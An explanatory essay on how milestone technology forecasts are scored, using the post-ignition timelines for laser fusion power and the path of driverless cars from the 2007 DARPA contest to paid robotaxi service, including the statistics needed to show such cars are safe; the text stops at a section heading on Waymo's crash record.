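# Technology forecasts that expected the remaining problems to be solved by a milestone: the historical record

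## What a milestone forecast claims, and how its error is measured

In 2010 the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California planned to ignite fusion fuel reliably with its laser by the end of fiscal year 2012. Moses's paper from the laboratory, *The Path To Inertial Fusion Energy*, set out a plan for a demonstration power plant to follow by the mid-2020s.

A milestone forecast names a key achievement and expects the remaining practical problems to be solved by then or soon after. One such milestone is ignition in nuclear fusion, the point at which the fuel gives off more energy than it took to start the reaction. In other fields, the milestone has been a machine winning a contest or passing a test. The remaining problems are those that still separate the milestone from ordinary, affordable, reliable use.

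Some forecasters expect these obstacles to be gone when the milestone is reached. In June 1963 the *Chicago Tribune* carried an announcement by Frank Rosenblatt, who researched learning machines at Cornell University, of a machine that would listen to any conversation and type it out like an office secretary. He expected it to be operating by the fall. If the machine could do that, an office would need to do little more than buy one.

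Other forecasters expect problems to remain at the milestone but to be solved soon afterward, because success will attract money and people, or because the hard science will be done and only engineering will remain. Moses made this kind of forecast, listing what a power plant would still need after ignition and allowing about a dozen years for it. A forecast that no problems will remain at the milestone is wrong if even one serious problem is left, but a forecast that they will be solved "soon" can't be checked unless it gives a number of years.

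The obstacles themselves are of several kinds:

- **Reliability.** A demonstration has to work once, in the hands of the people who built the machine. Ordinary use means working nearly every time, for people who did not build it.
- **Cost.** Nobody asks a prototype to pay for itself.
- **Manufacture.** A laboratory can make a few perfect parts slowly. Moses reckoned that a laser fusion plant of 1,000 megawatts would use about 300 million fuel targets a year.
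- **Integration with other systems.** A new machine has to fit into a power grid, a road network or a hospital's records, none of which anyone designed for it.
- **Regulation.** Somebody has to license the product, and somebody has to be liable when it fails.
- **Demand.** Buyers have to prefer it, at its price, to what they already have.

Engineers can work directly on the reliability, cost and manufacture of their own machine. They have much less influence over regulators, buyers and the owners of the systems around it, and some of those people can't begin their work until there is something to inspect. Under Moses's plan, engineers would use the demonstration plant to certify components for the commercial plants, so part of the certification had to wait until the demonstration plant was built.

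### Slip and lag

Two dates matter in scoring such a forecast: the date of the milestone and the date of ordinary use. The milestone slip is the actual date of the milestone minus its forecast date. The lag is the time from the milestone to ordinary use. Since ordinary use arrives at the milestone date plus the lag, the error in the forecast date of use is the sum of two smaller errors:

total error = milestone slip + (actual lag − forecast lag)

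In an invented example, a company forecasts in 2000 that its machine will pass a decisive test in 2010 and be in ordinary use by 2015. The machine passes the test in 2013 and comes into ordinary use in 2025.

| | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 2010 | 2013 | 3 years |
| Lag | 5 years | 12 years | 7 years |
| Ordinary use | 2015 | 2025 | 10 years |

The company's forecast was off by ten years. Three of those years are slip, because the company misjudged how hard the test was. The other seven are lag, the error in its claim about what would be left to do after the test. That claim is what makes this a milestone forecast. If the company had expected the obstacles to be gone on the day of the test, its forecast lag would have been zero and, with the same history, its total error would have been 15 years, 12 of them lag.

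A lag can more than double without any single job taking longer than planned. Suppose three obstacles remain after the test, and they take four, five and three years to remove. The lag is five years, the length of the longest job, if three teams can work on them at once, but twelve years if each job has to wait for the one before it. The company in the example could have estimated the length of every job correctly and been wrong only about whether the jobs could be done at the same time.

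Measuring the two errors separately also reveals mistakes that cancel. Suppose the machine had passed its test in 2006, four years early, and had still come into ordinary use in 2015, as forecast. The total error would be zero, even though the slip was minus four years and the lag was four years longer than expected. A record that counted only lateness would miss the negative errors that overly cautious forecasts produce.

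The rule needs dates, and forecasters often don't supply them. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study of past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead, found that it was hard to learn much from them, partly because they were often worded too loosely to judge. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation might be twenty years or thirty-five, and "substantially" could cover almost any outcome. With such a forecast, we can at best report how long things actually took.

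The choice of end point can change the measured error by decades. Moses gave separate dates for a demonstration plant (the mid-2020s), a one-gigawatt commercial demonstration (the 2030s) and widespread fusion power (around 2050). Only the last date refers to ordinary use. Scoring the 2050 forecast against the mid-2020s date, or counting a demonstration plant as the arrival of fusion power, tests a claim that Moses did not make.

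### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel suggested why such forecasts fail long before anyone had a large record to score. In *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972) quotes Bar-Hillel's critique of a 1966 meeting, published in the newsletter of a computing society's special interest group on artificial intelligence. Bar-Hillel complained that people who get a computer to do something new then believe that "the remaining steps are nothing more than an exercise in technical ability". He thought that going from not being able to do a thing at all to doing it a little is a much smaller step than going on to do it well.

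This is the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating an early success as evidence that the last step will also succeed. Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel's version too generous. He argued that calling something a first step already assumes that more steps of the same sort would eventually reach the goal, and a researcher needs some reason to believe that. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his 2012 restatement, which describes the fallacy as the belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, is movement along a continuum that ends in artificial intelligence. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

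If Bar-Hillel is right, the lag will be much longer than the forecaster expects, but if Dreyfus is right about a particular project, its approach may never reach the goal, in which case the lag would never end.

An early success is at least some evidence about the last step, so the argument can't be right if it is taken strictly to mean that it is none. If an approach had failed its early test, its backers would have had reason to lower their hopes. Passing must therefore give them some reason to raise their hopes, since a test that could only lower them would not be worth running. How much they should raise them depends on how many approaches that eventually fail also pass the test.

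Suppose that 20 of 100 approaches to a problem can reach the goal, and that all 20 pass an early test. If 48 of the 80 dead ends also pass, an approach that passes has a 29 percent chance (20 of 68) of reaching the goal, up from 20 percent before the test. If only 8 dead ends pass, the chance rises to 71 percent (20 of 28). Climbing a tree is a test that nearly every dead end passes. People easily mistake a 29 percent result for a 71 percent one, or for a certainty, because they rarely know how many dead ends would have passed.

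Rosenblatt's learning machines also have a mixed record. They were perceptrons, simple networks loosely modeled on nerve cells. By 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert had reported that such machines usually did well on very simple problems but got rapidly worse as the problems got harder. Dreyfus called the enthusiasm for them "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy". Yet Mitchell, who is herself skeptical of optimistic forecasts about AI, describes the perceptron as a rudimentary precursor of the deep neural networks that took off around 2010 and are now used for speech recognition and machine translation.

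It was also a very early one. Roughly half a century separates the fall of 1963, when Rosenblatt's typing machine was due, from the rise of deep networks. According to Mitchell, huge datasets scraped from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods supplied what had been missing. Rosenblatt had neither the web nor such chips, and no amount of effort at Cornell would have produced them. This case strongly supports Bar-Hillel's point about distance. It does not support Dreyfus's stronger point about direction, although a note in the same book concedes that a sufficiently complex neural network might still learn.

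Other first steps from those years led to little. The General Problem Solver, a program with which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon hoped to capture human reasoning, was also celebrated early on, but Dreyfus could already report that it had been abandoned. An observer in 1963 would have had a hard time telling which of the two would lead further, because an early success is weak evidence about the last step. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of the opposite error, which was to take his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to think that none exists. A critic's failure to imagine the last step may be even weaker evidence than an early success.

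### Hazards in reading the record

Embarrassing old forecasts are easier to find than accurate ones, because people have little reason to quote a forecast once it has come true. Collections of old forecasts also tend to leave out people who thought a technology was impossible or centuries away, since they seldom published a date for it.

One of the best-known early forecasts about AI appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970, which quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such predictions to their sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, found that Minsky had vehemently denied saying it. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald, which casts some doubt on its other details. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the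 field, only 27 percent expected computers to show adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42 percent thought it would take more than 50.

An accurate quotation can still mislead when it is taken out of context. Mitchell's examples of overconfidence include Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do. Muehlhauser restores the surrounding sentences, in which Simon distinguished what machines could do technologically from what it would be economical to have them do. Simon expected people to keep the jobs where their comparative advantage was greatest, such as handling rough and irregular surroundings. He was still far too optimistic about the machines, but he did not forecast that they would take over all work by 1980. Scoring him as if he had would attribute to him an error about cost and demand that he didn't make.

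Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973 and thinks some of the founders really did expect success within a couple of decades. But a list of famous quotations is a poor sample of AI forecasts. Even a more systematic collection of individual forecasts that he examined drew about 70 percent of its entries from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

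Unfinished cases distort the record in the other direction. If a technology has passed its milestone but is not yet in ordinary use, its lag so far is only a minimum. Someone looking at the invented company in 2020 would have seen a lag of at least seven years and a total error of at least five, half the eventual error. Leaving such cases out makes the distortion worse, because they are the slow ones. Suppose three technologies reached their milestones in 2000, and one came into use in 2004, another in 2010, and the third is still not in use in 2026. The two finished cases have an average lag of seven years. With the unfinished one counted at its minimum of 26, the average is more than 13. The median of all three is safer here because it is ten years however long the third technology takes.

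Who made the forecast, and why, also matters. A laboratory director who names a date may be setting a target for the staff or asking a government for money. The date may also carry a condition that other people omit when they repeat it. Moses's timetable, for example, depended on a robust development program alongside the ignition work. If nobody funds a plant, we learn little about whether engineers could have built it on time. Promoters know the work better than outsiders, but sincere ones still tend to underestimate how long their own task will take, even when they know similar tasks ran late (psychologists call this the planning fallacy). A missed promise is therefore weaker evidence about the obstacles than a missed forecast from someone with no stake in the project.

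A carefully considered forecast can be honest about its uncertainty and still be hard to test, because its range is so wide that hardly any outcome would count against it. In 1960, for example, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. He suggested that this left about five years to develop a close working partnership between people and computers and fifteen years to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

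## Fusion power: what was expected to follow ignition

Livermore ignited fusion fuel on December 5, 2022, a little over ten years after the deadline in Moses's plan. It used the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a laser whose 192 beams enter a hollow cylinder about a centimeter long. The cylinder turns the light into x-rays, which crush a two-millimeter capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until their nuclei fuse.

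### Target gain and net electricity

The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules of light and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, according to Laser Focus World's *National Ignition Facility achieves fusion ignition* (2022). The target gain, which is the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered, was about 1.5.

The laser drew about 300 MJ from the grid to produce that pulse. In Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone*, a former head of NIF's construction points out that only about 0.25 MJ reached the capsule itself. The same shot therefore looks very different depending on what we count as the input:

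| Input | Amount | Fusion energy divided by input |
|---|---|---|
| Energy reaching the capsule | about 0.25 MJ | about 13 |
| Laser light delivered to the target | 2.05 MJ | about 1.5 |
| Electricity drawn from the grid | about 300 MJ | about 0.01 |

Only the last ratio matters for selling electricity, and it makes fusion look further from that goal than it is, because a power plant would use a different laser from NIF's. In Rev's transcript of the announcement (2022), a speaker explains that NIF's designers wanted as much laser energy as possible and did not try to make the laser efficient.

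Moses's paper has the numbers needed to work out what gain such a plant would need. For each unit of electricity that goes into the laser,

electricity out = laser efficiency × target gain × blanket gain × efficiency of turning heat into electricity

The blanket is a lithium-containing layer that surrounds the chamber and absorbs the neutrons from the reaction. Further nuclear reactions inside it add some heat. Moses assumed a laser efficiency of about 12 percent, a blanket gain of 1.25, and a heat-to-electricity efficiency of 40 to 50 percent. If heat-to-electricity efficiency is 45 percent, a plant would break even at a target gain of about 15, ignoring the power for its pumps and other equipment. At a gain of 60, the low end of what Moses considered commercially acceptable, it would produce about four units of electricity for each unit the laser used.

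The best shot reported by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), on April 7, 2025, released 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ of laser light, a gain of 4.13. Even with the laser and turbines that Moses hoped for, a plant with that gain would generate only about 28 percent of the electricity its laser used.

Livermore also plans to raise the laser's maximum energy to 2.6 MJ, which could allow yields above 30 MJ. A 30 MJ shot at that energy would have a gain of about 12. NNSA, the federal agency responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile, approved the upgrade in April 2026 for its weapons work (NNSA, 2026). For now, Livermore has cut the maximum from 2.2 MJ to 1.9 MJ, less than the record shot used, while it refurbishes worn equipment that has been shedding debris. In *National Ignition Facility Update*, NIF's director, Brunton (2026), reports increased damage to the optics and calls the limit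 temporary.

### Livermore's plan for a power plant

The laboratory called its power-plant program LIFE, for Laser Inertial Fusion Energy. The program's target dates changed before NIF had achieved ignition. Laser Focus World's *LASER FUSION-FISSION* reported that in October 2008 a senior Livermore manager was confident that NIF would make a credible attempt at ignition in 2010. In 2009 Fusion Power Associates, a nonprofit group, reported that the laboratory was aiming for a pilot plant in 2020 and a demonstration plant in 2030. A year later Moses expected the demonstration plant to be running by the mid-2020s. The early version of LIFE combined fusion with fission, so the two dates for the demonstration plant may not refer to the same machine.

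Documents from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory differed on how soon fusion would matter to the grid. Moses's paper put widespread fusion power around 2050. The laboratory's brochure *Laser Inertial Fusion Energy* suggested that, with aggressive development and investment, LIFE plants could be powering a substantial part of the grid by the 2030s.

In July 2011, Mike Dunne, the director of LIFE, wrote in *An Energy Revolution Needs LIFE* that he expected ignition "in the near future", followed by a demonstration plant in the 2020s. He argued that LIFE could save decades compared with other approaches to fusion because it used ordinary materials and borrowed technology from other industries, such as semiconductor manufacturing.

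Livermore knew that much work would remain after ignition. A table in Dunne's slides, *Overview of NIF and the LIFE Power Plant* (2011), lists 37 technical and licensing issues and rates 23 of them high in consequence. The issues include hitting a moving capsule with the laser, clearing the chamber between shots, recovering tritium from the coolant and obtaining a license. Dunne still concluded in the same slides that LIFE could deliver a working plant by the 2020s.

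The distance on a few of these issues was very large:

| | LIFE plant | NIF |
|---|---|---|
| Shots | about 15 a second | one or two a day in 2014 |
| Fuel capsules | about 1.3 million a day | small numbers at high cost |
| Target gain | 60 | 4.13 at best |
| Laser efficiency | about 12 percent | about 0.5 percent |

Dunne's *Pathway from the National Ignition Facility to an operational LIFE power plant* (2013) gives the firing rate as 900 cycles a minute. At that rate, a plant running continuously would use just under 1.3 million capsules a day, roughly a million times as many as NIF.

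Each capsule also has to be cheap. A 1,000-megawatt plant firing 15 times a second would generate about 18.5 kilowatt-hours per shot. If it sold power at five cents a kilowatt-hour, each shot would bring in about 93 cents to cover the capsule, the staff and the cost of the plant. Dunne's target of less than a dollar per capsule would be far too loose at that price. Moses reported models in which mass production brought the cost down to 20 or 30 cents, but nobody had yet made capsules in such volumes to the required precision.

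Dunne's *Overview of the LIFE Power Plant* (2011) reported a calculated gain of 80 to 90 at 1.8 MJ of laser energy, before allowing for imperfections. He called the calculations conservative. NIF's best gain since then, achieved with more laser energy, is about a twentieth of that.

The most detailed schedule appeared after the deadline for ignition had been missed. Anklam (2013), in *Summary of LIFE Delivery Plan*, allowed three years after ignition for development, seven to design and build the demonstration plant, and three to verify its operation. He called these durations indicative because they depended on funding and technical progress. Technology development and new manufacturing capacity would cost about $2 billion, and the plant another $4.5 to $6.5 billion. The plan relied on developing the main parts separately and in parallel. Some of that work would have had to wait if a problem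 with the capsule had forced a change in the laser, or if a regulator had asked for a different chamber.

Livermore shelved LIFE less than a year later. *Livermore ends LIFE* (Physics Today, 2014) reported that the best NIF shot at the time had released only about one percent as much fusion energy as the laser delivered. The laboratory's acting director said the work would concentrate on ignition until there was more progress. Robert McCrory, who ran a rival laser laboratory at the University of Rochester, thought Livermore had oversold LIFE. He pointed out that NIF had taken 13 years to build even without power-handling equipment, and that nobody could manufacture enough laser glass for the plant.

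### Scoring the forecast

Moses's deadline for reliable ignition was September 30, 2012, the end of fiscal year 2012. The first ignition came ten years and two months later. Because a single success does not show reliability, the delay in reaching reliable ignition was at least that long. Moses also expected gains of 10 to 20 from the ignition shots, but the record is 4.13.

The physics of ignition itself caused much of this delay. After reviewing the failed campaign, the NNSA concluded that its computer models were missing physics needed for a confident prediction, and it also blamed the program's management, according to Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016). In 2016 the government no longer assumed that NIF would ignite.

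Some critics were too pessimistic. Stephen Bodner, a former director of laser fusion at the US Naval Research Laboratory, predicted in 1995 that instabilities would keep NIF from crushing its fuel capsules evenly enough to ignite. In 2016 he thought the government's review had vindicated him. Ignition was difficult, as he had expected, but NIF achieved it in 2022 using the x-ray method he had criticized.

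Progress had also come in jumps that neither side could have predicted from the earlier results. Hall (2021) reported in *National Ignition Facility experiment puts researchers at threshold of fusion ignition* that a shot in August 2021 released 1.3 MJ, 25 times NIF's record from 2018.

It is too early to judge Moses's forecast of the lag between ignition and the demonstration plant. He allowed about 12 or 13 years, which ends around 2035 when counted from ignition in December 2022. The plant is already later than the mid-2020s date he gave, but all of the delay so far is due to ignition coming later than he forecast.

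A statement by Livermore's director, Kim Budil, suggests that the forecast lag was too short. On the day the laboratory announced ignition, she said that "a few decades of research" could put it in a position to build a power plant, as the trade magazine Buildings reported. Before ignition, Moses had allowed less time for a working plant than Budil now expected before construction could start. According to the American Institute of Physics's *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*, all the speakers took care not to suggest that the rest of the path was simple. Budil's estimate is also a forecast and may be wrong, but she gave the longer timeline even though she had the ignition result and every reason to celebrate it.

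### How researchers' expected dates have moved

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023), a review in the *Journal of Fusion Energy*, provides a larger sample than one program at one laboratory. It covers estimates that researchers made between 1985 and 2022 of how far off fusion was. Takeda, Keeley and Managi found 45 articles by searching databases for articles on fusion with phrases such as "years away" and then following references. From each article they took the number of years to either a demonstration plant or a commercial one, and they fitted lines and curves to the results.

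In straight-line fits to the forecasts, the expected wait shrank by about 0.25 years per year for demonstration plants and 0.43 for commercial ones, according to the article's table of results (the text swaps the two figures). The wait would have shrunk by one year every year if forecasters had kept predicting the same date, and not at all if fusion were always 30 years away, as the old joke says. The expected dates therefore moved later by about seven and a half years per decade for demonstration plants and nearly six for commercial ones. Neither trend is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17).

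Curves fit the forecasts better than straight lines. The expected wait for a demonstration plant peaks at 29 years in 2006 and then falls, while the wait for a commercial plant peaks at 53 years in 2001. In its conclusion, the paper puts the wait at 19.3 years three decades before it was written and 17.8 years at the time of writing, and takes the recent fall as a sign that progress is accelerating.

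But the same figures also show that the date researchers expected moved about 28 years later over a period of 30 years. A wait of 19.3 years from about 1992 ends around 2011, and a wait of 17.8 years from 2022 ends around 2040.

The sample is also weak, as Takeda and colleagues partly acknowledge. They did not design the review to be systematic, and searching for "years away" tends to find people repeating the joke. They counted the number in the joke as the writer's own expectation, so "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy" goes into the regression as a forecast of 50 years. They list Moses with a wait of 20 years, taken from a 2010 chapter, although his conference paper that year gave the mid-2020s. Several of the shorter recent waits come from the plans of private companies, which need to persuade investors. The fall in waits since the 2000s may reflect better prospects, more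 salesmanship or both, and the regression can't separate them.

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plotted forecasts made between 1986 and 2025, mostly about magnetic fusion, in which magnets hold the hot fuel in place. They took these forecasts from existing collections, so many may also appear in the 2023 review. They fitted straight lines to the data and concluded that a conventional magnetic reactor would not arrive in the foreseeable future.

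Extending the straight lines in the 2023 review until the wait reaches zero is a poor way to predict when fusion will arrive, because it puts commercial fusion power in about 2100, about five years before the first demonstration plant. Rafelski and Steinmetz also have a stake in the matter, since they favor rival approaches to fusion and call the international ITER reactor project the main obstacle to those approaches. They say they would be surprised if no reactor unrelated to ITER were operating before 2039.

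### What the cost forecasts assume

A working plant would still have to compete on price. Forecasters usually expect the first plant to be expensive and later ones to get cheaper as builders gain experience. The learning rate is the fraction by which the cost falls each time the number of plants built doubles. If the first plant costs C₁ and the learning rate is x, the nth plant costs

Cₙ = C₁ × (1 − x)^d, where d is the number of doublings, so that n = 2^d

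*Too cheap to meter?* (Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, gathered cost data from 56 publications and calculated the learning rates they imply, which its abstract puts at more than 30 percent. For comparison, the study cites historical rates of 2 to 15 percent for nuclear fission, and some cases in which fission plants became more expensive as countries built more of them.

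The tenth plant costs about 31 percent as much as the first at a learning rate of 30 percent, but 58 to 94 percent as much at the fission rates.

The study's detailed results are less striking than its abstract. The average rate is 30 percent for inertial fusion, the kind NIF does, but 19.5 percent for magnetic fusion and 20.7 percent for hybrids of the two. The literature contained no cost estimates for a first inertial or hybrid plant, so Böhnlein and colleagues created their own by adding 30 and 50 percent to the magnetic figure. The inertial rate therefore depends partly on this assumption. The magnetic rate uses published costs for both first and later plants, but the first-plant costs include ITER, an experiment that will not sell electricity and whose high cost makes the later savings look larger.

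The best-supported figure is therefore about 20 percent. This is above the range for fission but near the top of the 8 to 20 percent that experts in a separate survey considered feasible. The paper recommends that governments concentrate on renewables instead of waiting for fusion, a harsher conclusion than this comparison supports. Still, savings from experience can come only after the first few plants are built, so each year of delay in the first plant also delays those savings.

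### Whether money was the obstacle

Supporters of fusion often reply that its forecasts assumed funding that never came. If so, the missed dates reflect government decisions more than engineering problems. Moses's timetable did assume funding, and Livermore closed LIFE in 2014, so if no plant exists in 2035, he can fairly say that nobody tried his plan.

The same defense does not work for ignition, because the government spent $3.5 billion on NIF and paid for the full campaign. The review of the campaign's failure cited problems with the models and the management.

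There is better evidence that the later steps were neglected. In 2012 the US utilities' research institute complained in *Program on Technology Innovation* that electricity generation looked like an add-on to fusion research. It recommended more work on the engineering and operation of a power plant. Stephen Dean, president of Fusion Power Associates, told Physics Today that the government's magnetic fusion program had also shifted from energy to science. In 1980 its backers promoted it as a program that would build a working power plant by 2000, but by 2016 the government classified it as a science program.

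LIFE's history suggests that a delay in reaching a milestone can leave more work to do afterward. Livermore stopped the power-plant program because ignition was late. Engineers could have kept developing the laser, the capsule factory and the chamber while physicists worked on ignition, and the laboratory did continue some of that research, but the organized effort to turn these parts into a power plant had to wait. When funders treat a milestone as permission to start the remaining work, a delay in reaching it also postpones work that might have been done in the meantime.

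### Private companies

Several private companies now promise fusion power sooner than the government programs do. Helion Energy has made the boldest commitment, a contract to supply Microsoft from a plant called Orion. In September, Axios reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) that the company had removed from its website a forecast that Orion would begin producing electricity by 2028. Helion now says the plant will "begin initial operations" that year, but does not define the phrase. One of its executives has said that the plant will not reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028.

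Helion also changed the milestone for Polaris, its earlier prototype. It had expected Polaris to demonstrate net electricity, meaning more electricity than the machine consumes, as soon as 2024. The stated goal is now electricity from fusion, which a machine could produce while consuming far more than it makes. Helion says that "net electricity" was badly defined and confusing. Anyone scoring the company should still use the original wording, under which the milestone is overdue.

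Two physicists published papers this year questioning whether Helion's approach can work. One argued that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and the other doubted that the fuel's ions could stay much hotter than its electrons, as the design requires. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy more efficiently than past estimates suggest, and can do so before the ions cool.

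Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a Massachusetts company, is taking a more conventional route with SPARC, a magnetic machine. The company expects SPARC to start operating "in coming months", according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an August post on its blog (Shankland, 2026). Its milestone is a Q above 1, where Q is the fusion energy produced divided by the energy needed to sustain the reaction. No magnetic machine has reached that, and the record is 0.63, which the European machine JET set in 1997.

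The company has some reason for confidence. Reviewers of the early design worried most about its new superconducting magnets, so the company built and tested those first. It has since tested 13 of the main production magnets and found that they perform alike. That is better evidence than LIFE had about its capsules or its laser. SPARC is also designed for a Q above 10, which leaves some margin if it underperforms.

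But Shankland then makes a forecast much like Livermore's. He writes that reaching a Q above 1 will prove that the company has the core physics, engineering, manufacturing and operations for its power plants, and will clear the path for fusion to spread across the world's grids. A brief run above 1 would provide little evidence that the walls of a plant can survive years of neutron bombardment, or that the plant can breed enough tritium to replace what it burns. Rafelski and Steinmetz think harvesting the neutrons' energy while breeding tritium is arguably harder than scaling up today's machines.

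## Driverless cars: from the 2007 road test to public service

Driverless cars have progressed further than fusion. They passed a famous road test in 2007 and now carry paying passengers, so we can measure much of what happened in between.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three contests for driverless vehicles. The first two took place in the desert. In 2004 no vehicle got a tenth of the way along the course, but in 2005 five finished a course of similar length. DARPA held the third contest in 2007 on the streets of a disused air base in California. The cars had to obey traffic rules, park, and take turns at intersections with each other and with hired professional drivers. Six cars finished.

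The organizers left out much of what makes city driving hard. There were no pedestrians or cyclists, the weather was fair, and the hired drivers knew they were sharing the road with robots. Each team also needed only one car to work for one day, with its engineers close by.

Members of the public could not hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat until October 2020, thirteen years after the 2007 road test. Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, opened that service in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Driverless rides followed in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026).

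### What the companies promised

Many companies expected to reach public service sooner, and with a more ambitious product. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, saved a list of forecasts about driverless cars as it stood in March 2017. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, counted 21 forecasts and found that 12 had passed their dates without coming true. Five years later, Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, counted 20, of which 18 had come due, and judged that none had come true, even late. He does not count a car as driverless if a person can help it remotely, so a more lenient judge might have accepted a few of the forecasts.

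Several companies gave up. Ford had expected to bring the technology to market in 2021. Brooks (2023) reported that Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. Uber paid another company $400 million to take its driverless-car division. General Motors shut down its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024 after nearly a decade and $10 billion.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the boldest forecast in April 2019, when he said that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, at fares well below those of Uber and Lyft. At the end of 2020 it had none. By December 2026 it had more than 1,300, according to a tracking site cited in Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*.

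Some of Musk's later forecasts came closer. In October 2024 he said Tesla expected to start unsupervised driving in Texas and California the next year. Brooks (2025) quotes this statement and notes that it was the eleventh year in a row that Musk had said something similar. Tesla removed the safety monitors from some of its Austin taxis in January 2026, only weeks late, according to UA.News' *Tesla launches robotaxi service in San Antonio*. Tesla still lacks the permits to carry passengers in California without a driver.

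| Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ford: driverless technology on the market | 2021 | Abandoned |
| Jaguar Land Rover: fully autonomous cars | 2024 | Missed |
| Musk: a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | About 1,300 |
| Musk: unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Texas in January 2026, California not yet |
| Musk: 500 robotaxis in Austin | 2025 | Just over 400 registered there in November 2026 |
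| Waymo: service in Austin and Atlanta | 2025 | Met |
| Waymo: service in five more named cities | 2026 | Met |

Waymo's forecasts in this table were much easier to get right because it already had a working service and was promising to repeat it elsewhere within a year or so. Ford and Jaguar Land Rover forecast that they would solve problems nobody had solved.

### Why a successful drive says little about safety

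Completing a difficult route shows that a car can handle what happened on that route that day. But safety depends mostly on situations that come up once in many thousands or millions of miles, and a demonstration will almost never include one.

Road accidents in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless car a thousand times as deadly would kill someone about every 92,000 miles. Nobody would allow it on the road, yet it would complete a 100-mile demonstration without killing anyone about 999 times out of 1,000. The organizers could improve its chances further by choosing the route and the weather.

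How far would a fleet have to drive to show that it is no more deadly than human drivers? In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked this out. If a fleet has r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

To be 95 percent confident that the fleet's true rate is no higher than r, we need a distance so long that a fleet with that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of covering it without a death:

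e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / r ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive about 275 million miles. Paddock told GlobalSpec that no developer had yet driven more than about 1.3 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before releasing them to the public.

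Because r is in the denominator, making a failure ten times rarer means driving ten times as far to confirm it. The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common events, such as injuries:

| Rate to confirm, per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single case |
|---|---|
| 77 injuries (the US rate in 2013) | 3.9 million |
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million |
| 0.109 deaths | 2.75 billion |

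This problem slows development as well as proof. After engineers remove 90% of a car's failures, they have to drive about ten times as far to find the next one, so the last failures take the longest to find even if they are as easy to fix as the first.

The test is also hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet half as deadly has a 22 percent chance. Even a fleet ten times safer than human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time. After one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles.

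Showing that a fleet is slightly better than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports RAND's estimate that confirming a 20 percent improvement would take 5 billion miles of driving. It argues that this and similar estimates by Mobileye and Volvo relied on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes, and it proposes a different method for fleets with ten or fewer fatal crashes. Confirming a small improvement still takes a great deal of driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin saw nothing outdated in RAND's calculation and expected other statistical methods to give similar answers.

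The formula also assumes that the car stays the same. Companies update their software frequently, and an update that fixes one failure can introduce another, so miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one.

RAND suggested adding other kinds of evidence, including simulation. Engineers can simulate a rare situation, such as a child running out from behind a truck, thousands of times with small changes instead of waiting for it to happen. But a simulator contains only situations somebody has recorded or thought of, and its pedestrians may not behave like real ones.

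Less severe crashes can also serve as a proxy for deaths, because they happen often enough to measure. This works only if cars that have fewer minor crashes also have fewer fatal ones, which may not hold for driverless cars because they can fail in ways that people don't. In 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit the pedestrian too, as a human driver probably would have done. It then dragged the person about 20 feet while pulling over, a danger that minor-crash rates would not have revealed.

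### Waymo's crash record

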